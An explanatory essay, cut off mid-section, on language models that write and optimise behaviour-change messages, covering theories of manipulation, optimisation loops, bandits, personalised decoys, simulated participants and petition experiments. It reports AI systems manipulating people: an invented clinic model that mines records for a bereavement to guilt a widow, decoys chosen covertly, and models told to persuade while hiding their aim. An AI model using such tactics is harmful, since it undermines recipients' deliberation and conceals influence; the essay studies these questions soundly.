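# AI-generated messages that change behaviour, and honesty, non-coercion and budget limits as safeguards against manipulation

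## What persuasion, nudges, incentives and manipulation are

Governments, companies and charities send messages to get people to vaccinate, pay a tax bill or turn up to an appointment. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes in response to instructions, can now write those messages, answer people who reply, and revise the wording using data on who acted. An intervention is anything that someone deliberately puts before people to change their behaviour. The sponsor is the person or organisation that wants the change and pays for the intervention, and the recipient is the person whose behaviour the sponsor wants to change. A sponsor can accept four restrictions on a language model used this way: its messages must be honest, they must not coerce, spending must stay within a limit, and recipients must learn who is paying and why. Whether these restrictions prevent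 manipulation depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### The clinic's problem

In an invented example, a clinic has 10,000 patients. If it does nothing, 30% of them, or 3,000 people, will come for a flu vaccination this winter. It has $20,000 and a language model to help raise that number.

The simplest tool is a message, which is text or speech addressed to the patient, such as "Flu vaccinations are free at the clinic from 3 October. The visit takes about ten minutes."

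A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves the options and their payoffs more or less as they were. For example, the clinic could book everyone in and write: "We have reserved a flu vaccination for you on Tuesday at 10.15. Reply NO to cancel." The behavioural economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term in their book *Nudge* (2008). Their definition excludes anything that forbids an option or significantly changes people's economic incentives. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (Hansen and Jespersen, 2013) points out that, taken literally, this is too broad, because a 10,000-volt electric shock is not an economic incentive and so could pass as a nudge. Hansen and Jespersen follow Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who also exclude anything that appreciably increases the time, trouble or social sanctions an option involves. Under this stricter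 definition, the reserved appointment is a nudge if the patient can cancel it with a one-word reply, but not if they have to telephone in working hours and wait in a queue.

Framing is the choice of wording or context in which to present facts. "Without the vaccination you lose your protection against flu this winter" describes a loss, but the clinic could present the same facts as a gain. In a standard medical example, a surgeon can describe an operation by its 90% survival rate or its 10% fatality rate. Some defenders of nudges argue that since every description has some frame, choosing one on purpose cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) responds with an analogy. Passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out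 of the door.

An incentive is a payment, discount or penalty that changes what an action is worth to the recipient, such as the offer "Have your flu vaccination by 30 November and we will give you a $5 grocery voucher." Sunstein (2024) writes that a nudge must not impose significant material incentives. "Significant" has no fixed threshold, so a free sticker is a borderline case, but a voucher that people would make the trip for is too significant an incentive to count as a nudge.

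The clinic wants the message and the payment that bring in the most additional patients, while the message stays honest, the patient stays free to refuse, and expected spending stays within the budget. Write *m* for the message, including any framing or nudge in it, and *p* for the payment to each vaccinated patient. Let *a*(*m*, *p*) be the share of patients who come, and *a*₀ the share who would have come anyway, here 0.30. Then the problem is:

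> choose *m* and *p* to maximise *a*(*m*, *p*) − *a*₀
>
> subject to
>
> *m* ∈ *H* (the message is one of the honest ones)
>
> (*m*, *p*) ∈ *F* (the offer leaves the patient free to refuse)
>
> *N* × *p* × *a*(*m*, *p*) ≤ *B* (expected payments stay within the budget)

*N* is 10,000 and *B* is $20,000. The formula leaves out the cost of running the model. The clinic pays everyone who comes, so if 40% come, it can pay each person at most $5.

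*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) describes a problem with the same structure, in which a shopkeeper wants her web page to steer AI shopping agents. She maximises the information the agents can use, without reducing the information human visitors can use by more than a small fixed amount. In both problems the quantity being maximised measures only effect, so a lie that brings in 500 patients scores the same as a good reason that brings in 500, and anything else the designer cares about has to be added as a constraint.

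Bayesian persuasion, which Frey and Ethayarajh summarise, is economists' standard explanation of how *m* can change behaviour without changing any payoff. Sender and recipient start with the same beliefs. The sender commits in advance to a rule for which signal it will send in which circumstances. The recipient knows the rule, sees the signal, updates her beliefs by the laws of probability and takes the action that now looks best to her, though her options and payoffs are unchanged. A recipient who reasons this well would learn the same thing from "90% survival" as from "10% fatality", unless she could infer something from the choice of frame. Otherwise, framing works only on a recipient with limited attention or patience, and accusations of manipulation usually start with such cases.

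### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

In the broad sense, "persuasion" is any influence on beliefs or actions through communication. In the narrower sense, rational persuasion, the sponsor gives reasons that the recipient can examine. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) say there are two ways to influence a decision: changing the options, or changing how the person understands them. An ordinary payment does the first and honest argument does the second. Susser and colleagues count both as persuasion, because each appeals openly to the recipient's own goals and she can turn it down.

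A clinic rationally persuades a patient, a 68-year-old widow, if it writes to tell her that people her age are more likely than younger adults to end up in hospital with flu, and that the vaccine lowers the risk. She can check both claims and weigh them.

Deception means intentionally causing a false belief, whether with a lie or a misleading true statement. A vaccine provider deceives a patient if it writes to her that this is the last week for vaccinations when it has doses until February.

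Coercion makes the consequences of refusing so bad, typically through a threat, that the person has no acceptable alternative. For example, a clinic might write, "Patients who are not vaccinated by 30 November will lose their place on our list." If the clinic has no power to remove patients from its list, the message is also deceptive.

Now suppose the model writes, "Your husband never missed his flu vaccination. Don't let him down." It had found in the records that he died in the spring. The claim about him is true, she loses nothing by refusing, and the text costs almost nothing to send. The message therefore satisfies all three constraints in the formula, at least on an ordinary reading, but most people would still call it manipulative.

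Rival accounts of manipulation broadly agree that it bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning. Coercion does neither, because a coerced patient knows why she acted and must be able to reason to see that she has no choice. Susser and colleagues say that a coerced person feels used, while a manipulated person feels played. They also treat nearly all deception as manipulation, though not the reverse.

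The clinic might reply that the widow is better off vaccinated. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to deliberate, and by the study's definition all manipulation causes it. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation works and the change goes against the person's interests, so the widow may suffer process harm without outcome harm. The researchers estimate process harm by counting manipulative cues, which are recognisable tactics such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt. They use changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes. It prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so it would be hard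 to apply to a message that gets an older woman vaccinated.

### Three accounts of manipulation

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to the recipient's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The word "sufficiently" makes manipulation a matter of degree, and it keeps the definition from covering a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice or a transport department that runs a vivid campaign against texting at the wheel. Suppose that skipping a vaccination raised the risk of a rare complication from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The message "Skipping it triples your risk" would be true, but Sunstein thinks it reasonable to call such a message mildly manipulative, because it alarms people whom the absolute figures would leave calm. He is less critical of loss frames used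 for a good purpose, truthful statements about what most people do, and defaults with a simple way out, because he argues that they still let people think the matter through.

Graphic warnings are the hardest case for this account. A photograph of a patient on a ventilator works through fear, but it may also help people understand the danger better than a percentage would. Sunstein responds that if a large part of the public understands more after seeing the picture, there is a good argument that nobody has manipulated them. That may well be right, but the clinic will rarely have this evidence when it sends the message. Susser and colleagues argue that how much reflection is enough is a question of values. They ask whether a kidnapper's reflection was sufficiently engaged if it was right to trick him. Sunstein had already said that "sufficiently" refers to the degree of deliberation, not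 to whether the influence is justified. This answers the kidnapper example but doesn't provide a way to measure how much deliberation is enough.

Sunstein words his definition a little differently in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' more recent *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), where he calls manipulation a form of trickery that fails to respect people as capable of reflective choice. He illustrates it by telling the interviewer how sad he would be, with two children and two dogs, if readers disliked his book. This is an open guilt trip, so it fits his older definition better than it fits the word "trickery".

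In his 1996 account, Robert Noggle defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. The widow does her husband no wrong by staying at home, so the message manipulates her by making her feel guilty about it. Philosophers who take this general approach disagree about whose standards count. Noggle used the influencer's own view of what is faulty, while others want an objective test. If a clinic sincerely overrated the danger of flu and frightened its patients accordingly, it would not be manipulating them under Noggle's test but might be under an objective one.

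Nagging is harder for Noggle's theory to explain. Suppose the clinic sends the same short, true reminder every day for a month, and a patient books to make it stop. She believes nothing false, and her irritation is appropriate. In 2025 Noggle widened the theory into what he calls the Mistake Account, under which pressure also manipulates when it gets people to act against their own better judgement. Acting that way is a mistake, though not a mistaken belief or feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince. The clinic's case remains difficult because the patient may correctly judge that ten minutes in a waiting room would bother her less than another month of texts, and then she would not be acting against her better judgement. Other philosophers avoid the problem by treating pressure short of coercion as manipulation in its own right. Ruth Faden,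 Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient does not take a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes it to stay on good terms with him.

Susser and colleagues characterise manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the recipient is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), also includes targeting and exploiting people's weaknesses in its definition of online manipulation. Strictly, though, only hiddenness is necessary. Exploiting a weakness is the means of manipulation, and close targeting makes it worse.

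They argue for this with two stories about martinis. In the first, friends parade fine martinis in front of a man who loves martinis but ought not to drink. He sees what they are doing, so his decision is his own. In the second, friends who know he worries about his weight quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them, and he stays sober. They argue that he has been manipulated, even though the articles may be accurate and the decision is better by his own standards, because his friends' plan influenced his thinking without his knowledge.

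They therefore disagree with Sunstein about ordinary messages such as "Most patients your age have had theirs". Sunstein sees a true statement that people can reason with. They discuss a similar message from the state of Minnesota, which told residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, and find it plausibly manipulative if its purpose was hidden.

Their account has the most trouble with the open guilt trip, which most people call manipulation even though it is hard to miss. They reply that a person who cannot resist the guilt has been coerced, and that a person who could resist but doesn't has acted on a bad reason. Neither description fits the widow well. Nobody has taken an option away from her, and "a bad reason" leaves out that the sender picked it because it would work. Their account does still count her message as manipulative for another reason, because although she can see the appeal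 to guilt, she cannot see that a program searched her records for a recent death and chose the wording because of it. They apply the same reasoning to a reported Facebook practice, which Facebook denied, of aiming advertisements at teenagers at moments when they felt worthless. This would be manipulative, they argue, since few of the teenagers would know why that advertisement had appeared just then.

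Some philosophers doubt that a definition of manipulation is needed. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics it is often enough to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. Rules against lying and threatening work this way. Each rule addresses one feature, so together they can fail to cover features that nobody thought to list.

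### The publicity test

Thaler and Sunstein also proposed a practical check that doesn't require a definition of manipulation. Their rule, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, is that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. They recommend the same rule to private firms. One reason for the rule is that exposure would be embarrassing. The other is respect, because an official who uses a method they could not defend in public is treating people as tools.

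The clinic could put up a notice saying that it reserves appointments because people tend to keep the ones they have, but it could hardly put up one saying that it searches records for bereavements and mentions the dead in its messages. The widow's message therefore fails the test, and nobody has to decide whether the clinic's fault was making her feel guilty or secretly searching the records.

Hansen and Jespersen think that asking whether the sponsor would defend a nudge publicly is too weak a test. A sponsor may be willing to defend something objectionable, such as subliminal advertising that a company announces in advance. Thaler and Sunstein reject that practice even when it is disclosed, because nobody can see it at work or monitor it. But this stronger rule would also forbid smaller plates in cafeterias, and the road stripes in Chicago that make drivers feel they are speeding up before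 a dangerous bend, which Thaler and Sunstein themselves offer as an example of nudging. Hansen and Jespersen instead ask whether the recipient could reasonably be expected to work out, from the nudge itself, what it is for and how it works. Footprints painted on the floor towards the stairs pass this test. The clinic's reserved appointment also passes, because the recipient can read in the text what the clinic has done and how to undo it. The loss-framed sentence probably fails, because Hansen and Jespersen count clever wording of medical choices among the nudges that people cannot see through. A message can pass the test of what its sponsor could defend and fail the test of what its recipient could notice, or the reverse.

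### What a language model adds

A receptionist might draft four reminders in a free afternoon, while a language model can draft thousands at very little cost. The clinic can test them on small groups, keep the ones that work and ask the model for more like them. Repeating this cycle is called an optimisation loop. The clinic has to choose a measure of what works, and the convenient measure is often a proxy, such as clicks on a booking link instead of vaccinations.

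A language model, unlike a leaflet, can also reply to objections. If a patient writes that last year's vaccination gave her flu, the model can respond within seconds, and do the same for every other patient who writes in. Its replies can explain the matter to her or pressure her until she gives in.

Susser and colleagues observe that most nudges treat everyone alike. A cafeteria, for example, puts the same fruit at the same height for all its customers. Software that holds data about each person can tailor its nudges by looking for that person's weaknesses, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls hypernudging. The widow's message is a small example, since no one would have written it for 10,000 people.

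This makes intention harder to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an algorithm that tries variations and keeps the effective ones may settle on tactics that people would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires someone to intend the influence to be hidden. Others would trace it to designers who took too little care over how their system influences people. The clinic asked only for attendance. Perhaps nobody there decided to make use of a bereavement, and nobody has read most of the variants, in which case its director could not publicly defend the method or even describe it. A rule about the clinic's motives would not have stopped the message, so the rule would have to apply to the text and to the data that the model may use in writing it.

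## How a language model writes, tests and rewrites a message

A clinic that wants more patients to come for vaccination could run the optimisation loop like this:

1. Choose the behaviour, the recipients, a measure of success and the rules that every message must obey.
2. Have the model write a batch of candidate messages.
3. Delete the candidates that break a rule.
4. Send each remaining message to a random group of recipients, or show it to simulated ones, and record the measure.
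5. Have the model compare the results and write down what the successful messages had in common.
6. Add those lessons to the model's instructions, keep the best messages, and return to step 2.

The rules apply only in steps 1 and 3. After step 3, only the measure counts, so a lesson like "urgency works" can enter the next round's instructions whether or not the urgency was real.

Step 5 separates the loop from an ordinary A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of something to random groups and keeps the one that does better. *PAME-AI* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a paper about an automated system for writing texts to patients, points out that ten features of a message with three settings each allow 59,049 versions. If the clinic tried only 20 messages, each on 500 of its 10,000 patients, and all 20 were equally good, attendance in any two groups would still typically differ by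 about 2 percentage points by chance. The clinic therefore has to use the results from the few messages it can test to judge the rest, or find a cheaper audience for its tests.

### Two rounds of prescription messages

Luo and colleagues worked with a national service that texts patients a link to their prescription details after they see a doctor. In stage 1, the service randomly assigned 13 messages across 444,691 patient encounters. The default read, "Hi, it's Dr. Kristen Johnson's office. Review your Rx details here:" (Rx means prescription). Another included "Most patients find this useful", an appeal to social proof (the suggestion that other people are already doing something). Other messages mentioned the patient's future self or presented the link as the final step of the visit.

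The system then passed the results through four groups of agents, all running on the language model Claude Sonnet 4 with different instructions. Data agents checked the records. Information agents computed statistics, such as the click rate for each message and age group. Knowledge agents scored general claims, such as that personalised reminders work better than generic ones, from 0 to 1 by how well the statistics supported them. Wisdom agents wrote new messages using the claims that scored well. People reviewed the questions and hypotheses along the way.

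The agents concluded that urgency works better than social proof, that a message should open with the doctor's name and present the task as completing the visit, and that texts under 65 characters get more clicks. Older patients clicked more than younger ones.

With about 34,000 encounters per message, stage 1 allowed precise comparisons between any two texts, but the general lessons are less reliable. Only one of the 13 texts mentioned what most patients do, so its weaker result may have come from its wording rather than from social proof in general. None of the texts gave a deadline, and the closest any came to urgency was wording such as "While it's fresh". The agents also recorded that combining the doctor's authority with the sense of finishing a task was 1.7 times as effective as using a single strategy. That figure is hard to read as a ratio of click rates, because 1.7 times the 61%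 that the default later achieved would be more than 100%. A model can state a lesson more strongly than the data justify, and the next round's messages then depend on it.

For stage 2 the agents wrote 20 new messages, 15 using well-supported claims and 5 trying more speculative ideas. Their instructions banned loss framing and misleading urgency. The researchers' partner reviewed the batch and removed three messages. One of these, "Review your prescription when you're ready", was the only message of the 20 that explicitly left the timing to the patient. The remaining 17 went into a randomised trial of 74,908 patients, along with three messages from stage 1.

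| Message in stage 2 | Click rate | Lead over default |
|---|---|---|
| "Dr. Kristen Johnson: New Rx info needs quick review" | 68.76% | 7.49 pp |
| "Dr. Kristen Johnson: Final step from your visit - review prescription" | 65.72% | 4.45 pp |
| "Dr. Kristen Johnson: Review prescription to complete your visit" | 63.55% | 2.28 pp |
| Default | 61.27% | – |

If the service divided the patients evenly, each message went to about 3,700 people, and the standard error of the gap between two messages was about 1.1 percentage points. The winner's lead is nearly seven times that, so it is surely real, though perhaps slightly inflated, since the top scorer among 17 messages tends to have benefited from some luck. The lead of 2.28 points is only about twice the standard error, and with 17 new messages in the trial, a gap of that size can easily occur by chance.

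The worst of the 20 messages got about 53%, well below the default, so a sponsor who sent out the agents' messages without testing them could have got fewer clicks than before. The second message in the table is almost word for word one of the stage 1 texts. The main change is that "Dr. Kristen Johnson's office" has become "Dr. Kristen Johnson", so the text now seems to come from the doctor herself.

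*Beyond One-shot* (Luo, Agarwal and Gao, 2026) very probably reports a longer run of the same second trial as the earlier paper, so the two should count as one experiment, not as a finding and its replication. All three authors also worked on the earlier paper. Of the 693,139 patient visits reported, 444,691 are from the same stage 1. Stage 2 again has 17 new messages, now with 248,448 visits, more than three times as many as before. The best message now has a click rate of 69.8%, 6.5 points above the baseline, which implies a baseline of about 63.3%. Its lead is smaller than before, which is normal when more data come in on an early winner, although a change in the mix of patients could also explain it.

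The two stages in *Beyond One-shot* aren't a fair contest between methods, although the paper presents them as one. Behavioural experts with a chatbot wrote the stage 1 messages without any results, while the AI agents that wrote the better messages in stage 2 had results from 444,691 visits. We don't know what the experts would have written with the same results. The paper attributes the gain to the data, and leading language models failed when the researchers asked them to predict the winners without it. Human experts can fail at this too. In a large trial of ways to raise gym attendance, described in slides published by the National Academies, public health experts' predictions had no correlation with the results.

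A useful extra test would have the same model write messages without seeing the stage 1 data and include them in the same trial. Comparing the two sets would show how much of any improvement came from learning from the data and how much from writing more candidates.

### Clicks and medicine

The sponsor of a prescription message presumably wants patients to take their medicine, but a click only shows that someone opened a link. The patient still has to confirm their identity, collect the medicine and take it, possibly every day for years. The service's records include identity checks, redeemed prescriptions and patients who opted out of messages, but the headline results are click rates. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they measured short-term engagement and that longer studies are needed.

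Suppose 69% of patients click on message A and half of those collect their medicine, while 61% click on message B and 58% of those collect it. Message A gets more clicks, but only 34.5% of the patients sent it collect their medicine, against 35.4% for B. This could happen if A was vaguer and attracted people who only wanted to know what it was about. "New Rx info needs quick review" is rather vague in this way, since the patient has to tap to learn what the information is. The extra clicks may also come from people who would have collected their medicine anyway.

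*Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments in East Africa that measured behaviour itself, after farmers received advice by text message. The texts raised the odds that a farmer adopted a recommended practice by a factor of 1.22, which would take an adoption rate of 30% to about 34%. Repeating the message increased the effect, but behavioural framings did not. The experiments were in farming, not medicine, and didn't test thousands of variants, but they are a reason not to assume that wording which raises click rates by 7 points will change behaviour by a similar amount.

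### Sending more people the better message

In a simple trial, the sponsor decides in advance how many people will get each message, so people keep getting weaker messages even after one is clearly ahead. A bandit algorithm, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, sends the better-performing messages to more people while the trial is still running. It has to keep trying the others occasionally, in case their poor early results were due to chance.

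One common rule gives every message a score and sends the next recipient the message with the highest:

> score = average result so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the number of recipients so far and *n* is the number who got this message. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is large when few people have received the message and shrinks as more people receive it.

Suppose the clinic has three messages that would really bring in 40%, 34% and 30% of patients, and suppose it could see each result before sending the next message. The rule would divide the patients roughly like this:

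| True attendance rate | Sent, after 1,000 patients | Sent, after 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 520 | 7,620 |
| 34% | 280 | 1,550 |
| 30% | 200 | 830 |

After 1,000 patients, the best message has a score of 0.40 plus a bonus of 0.16, and the worst has a score of 0.30 plus a bonus of 0.26. Both total 0.56, so under the rule the clinic is still sending both. By the end, about 3,820 patients have come for vaccination, compared with about 3,470 if the clinic had sent each message to a third of the patients.

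In practice the clinic can't see each result before sending the next message, because patients may take weeks to come in. Clicks arrive much faster, and in the prescription trials most came within an hour. A sponsor using a bandit therefore has another reason to settle for a proxy such as clicks. The bandit also collects little evidence about the messages it abandons, which leaves less evidence for step 5.

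A contextual bandit keeps separate scores for different kinds of recipient. Namikoshi, Shamma and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute used one in *Leveraging Language Models and Bandit Algorithms to Drive Adoption of Battery-Electric Vehicles* (2024) to choose two of eight topics, such as battery life or American-made products, for a language model to raise with recipients of a given age and gender. The model then wrote one persuasive sentence. The recipients were language models playing people with census-based profiles, and they rated electric cars from 0 to 100 before and after reading the sentence.

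The bandit raised ratings by 3.39 points on average. Choosing the topics at random raised them by 3.62, and letting the model write without assigned topics raised them by 3.04. With 1,000 conversations per method and a standard deviation of about 11.5 points, these differences could easily be due to chance. The bandit probably learned so little because it had too few conversations for each option. Eight topics make 28 pairs, which across four groups of people gives 112 combinations, with about nine conversations each. After nine conversations, the uncertainty bonus is about 1.2, while a 10-point change in rating adds only 0.05 to the average, so the rule would still have been choosing the pairs roughly in turn.

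### Tailoring the options to the person

The more narrowly a sponsor divides its audience, the less data it has on each group. A language model can work with less group data because it can estimate from a person's profile what might sway them. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) describes a five-week trial in Beijing in which an agent rewrote each student resident's energy-saving message using their profile and earlier interactions. A language model can also tailor the options each person is offered.

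In *Large Language Models Enable Personalized Nudges to Promote Carbon Offsetting* (2025), Maksimenko, Xin and colleagues did this with decoys, which are options that hardly anyone is meant to choose. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) gives the standard definition of a decoy as an option that is worse in every respect than the one the designer wants to promote, but not worse in every respect than the competing one. For example, an airline could offer to offset half of a flight's carbon emissions for $8 or all of them for $16, and then add a third offer of 80% for $18. The third offer costs more than the $16 one and offsets less, but it offsets more than the $8 one. Some people who would have picked the $8 offer now choose the $16 one because it looks good next to the third.

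The researchers used language models to imitate how different travellers choose, designed a decoy for each type of traveller, and tested the decoys in 3,495 surveys from China, Germany, India, Singapore and the United States. Personalised decoys raised offsetting rates by 3–7% compared with uniform ones. If that is a relative increase, a rate of 30% would rise to between 31% and 32%. The range pools all five countries, so personalisation may have had no effect in some of them. The researchers estimate that the change would offset another 2.3 million tonnes of CO₂ a year, but this assumes that passengers would spend their own money as their survey answers suggest.

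Most of the gain came from sceptical travellers with little trust in offset programmes. A decoy changes how the other offers look by comparison, but it gives these travellers no information about whether the programmes work, which is presumably what they doubt. Each offer can be genuine, so a rule against false statements would not prohibit the decoy. A traveller would also struggle to work out why the third offer was there, and even more to know that a model had picked it for people like them. This is a fairly clear case of manipulation on accounts that focus on hidden influence.

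Tailoring can also work less well in practice than tests on past data suggest. *Targeting, Personalization, and Engagement in an Agricultural Advisory Service* reports experiments on calls to farmers in rural India, from a service with over a million users. When the researchers tested their targeting rules on unused data from the same weeks, engagement rose by up to 8%. When they applied the rules to real users in later weeks, the gains were substantially smaller. Conditions change, so a rule that closely fits farmers one month may not fit them the next.

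### Testing on simulated people

The carbon-offset researchers used a model in place of travellers only while designing the decoys, and then surveyed real people. Testing only on models would be cheaper. *Automated Prototyping of Behavioral Experiments with Large Language Models* describes a loop with no human recipients, in which one language model proposes ways of introducing a psychological task, others play the participants, and the first revises its proposals according to how they behave. The paper presents this loop as preparation for human trials. A clinic in a hurry might skip those trials, so it matters whether simulated patients respond as real ones do.

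*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared people with eight language models in a game with hidden prizes. Players choose a basket and can spend points to see what is inside before they decide. In some rounds, the game offers one basket as the default. People earned 161 points on average without the default and 175 with it. Four of the models had the same score with the default, 179.54 points, which suggests that they accepted it practically every time. The models also overreacted to suggestions and highlighted information. Asking them to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, changed how they searched for information but didn't eliminate their oversensitivity. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest.

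In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tested whether simulated people can stand in for real ones. They ran 15,000 simulated conversations to narrow seven strategies for encouraging environmentally friendly behaviour to four. They then tried these four on about 1,200 real Americans, on simulated copies of those people, and on 1,200 invented characters. Some participants read a fixed text and others talked to a chatbot for five rounds. On one questionnaire about sustainable shopping, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, scores rose by about 0.02 for real people, 0.14 for the simulated copies and 0.25 for the invented characters.

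There was also no sign that the simulation ranked the strategies correctly, which would have made its errors of size matter less. Across the four strategies, the correlation between simulated and real participants' scores after the intervention was −0.91 for attitudes to climate policy and −0.89 for belief in climate change. Neither figure was statistically significant, and four strategies are too few to show that the ranking was truly reversed, but the results give no reason to trust it. The simulated participants also changed their answers about how much single-use plastic they used, though a short chat can't change past use. Real participants' answers hardly changed. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the models were giving socially desirable answers.

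The real people never saw the strategies that the simulation had rejected. One of these was scientific information, which was about as close to rational persuasion as any strategy on the list. It might have failed with people too, but a sponsor relying on the simulation would not find out whether it did.

Hut and Masoero (2026), both of Amazon, simulated 67 past tests of marketing material in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* They used 1,000 agents per test, each with the profile of a real customer who had taken part. The simulated effects were much too large, with an average error several times the size of a typical real effect.

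The agents picked the right direction in 70% of tests, while always guessing that the new version would win would have scored 57%. The researchers estimate that a second run of the same real test would agree with the first only 69% of the time, because most effects were small and the data noisy. The simulator also leaned towards predicting improvements, which raises its score when most past changes were improvements. On a measure that takes confidence into account, it scored 0.70, while answering "fifty-fifty" every time would have scored 0.75. When Hut and Masoero sorted the results into launch, harmful and inconclusive, the simulator agreed with the real test 41% of the time, against 33% for random guessing.

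The researchers could correct much of the exaggeration in the agents' predictions. Before each test, they had the agents predict customer behaviour that was already on record, measured how far the predictions overshot, and applied the same correction to the agents' predictions for the test. In 16 of the tests, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77. But a forecast of "no effect" would also do well when nearly all the true effects are small. The loop depends on identifying the better message, and shrinking every forecast doesn't help the sponsor do that.

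These errors get worse when a sponsor uses simulated scores to choose among many candidate messages. Suppose the clinic's model writes 1,000 messages whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and a simulator scores each with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 3 points. The top scorer will appear about 10 points better than average, but its true advantage will be only about 1 point. A perfect test would have found a message about 3 points better than average. So even a poor simulator can help as a first filter, provided its errors are random.

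If simulated patients overreact to defaults, as the models in the basket game did, the top-ranked messages will be full of reserved appointments and preselected options. The model will then record in step 5 that defaults work best and produce more of them in the next round. Plain information about the vaccine may drop out, although nothing in the process has shown that real patients ignore it. Hut and Masoero warn that a message that would help occasional customers, or a minority whom the model imitates badly, may similarly be filtered out before any of them see it.

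Real data can fix some of this. *Agentic Economic Modeling* describes a large study of consumer choices in which adding uncorrected answers from language models made the estimates worse. The researchers then used 10% of the human data to learn how the models' answers were biased, and adding the corrected answers improved the estimates. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, are more cautious. They still run the real experiment and use the model's predictions only to account for some of the differences between participants, which makes the estimate more precise. They found modest gains, and bad predictions did no harm because the winning message was still determined by real recipients' responses.

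## How much AI-written messages change what people do

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes what is probably the largest, in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. Their views moved by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and conversations moved them 41% to 52% more than a single fixed message did. But participants can change a questionnaire answer without giving anything up, while the clinic needs patients to spend part of a day getting an injection. Far fewer experiments have measured behaviour that requires people to spend time or money.

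### Signatures on real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults that counted signatures on real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform, the welfare of mother pigs and the right of asylum seekers to work. Each participant rated their support for one petition, chatted with a language model for about seven minutes, rated the petition again and then had the chance to sign it. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

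The persuading models were told to get participants to sign without revealing this aim. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling or fluoride. The persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in study 1 (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in study 2 (March 2026), or about one extra signature for every five conversations in the second study.

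Study 2 used newer models, new strategies and two new petitions, so it is hard to say what produced its larger effect. One prompt, which told the model to give facts about the issue, appeared in both studies. Its effect rose from about 12 points to 16, so better strategies can't explain the whole increase.

The control group hadn't discussed the petition at all, so the figures include any effect a leaflet or volunteer might have had by holding someone's attention on the subject for seven minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed other experiments on petition signing and found that their own effects matched or exceeded many of those from doorstep canvassing and direct messages, although the studies varied widely.

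Actions that involved money or effort changed less. In study 1, participants who had talked to a persuading model gave 8p more of their bonus, which ranged from 50p to £4, to the organisation behind the petition. They could also click a button up to 100 times to earn the organisation 3p per click, and they made 2.3 more clicks, worth about 7p. That increase was no longer statistically significant without a single petition about child poverty. The models had more effect on where money went. When participants could switch a donation from the petition's organisation to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator, those who had talked to a persuading model were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it where it was.

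Study 2 compared eight strategies, each tried on about 1,000 people:

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Rise in signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 pp |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to sign | 21.2 pp |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 pp |
| Information about the issue | Give facts, evidence and expert findings | 16.2 pp |

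The other four strategies had results between those in the last two rows. One used vivid images to arouse empathy and outrage. Another told participants they were the kind of people who act on their values. A third had participants imagine regretting inaction, and the fourth explained what individual actions achieve.

If eight strategies were equally effective and each was tested on 1,000 people, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the best and worst. The true spread is therefore probably narrower than the observed 7.5 points, though a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all eight were equally effective. A sponsor who restricted the model to facts would have kept about two-thirds of the best strategy's effect. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rule out appeals to guilt or regret, but the models in the information condition still concealed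 their purpose, and a conversation full of factual claims may include false ones.

### Why opinions and signatures moved separately

Facts were much better at changing opinions. In study 1, the prompt asking for information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200, but both raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In study 2, the information strategy was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

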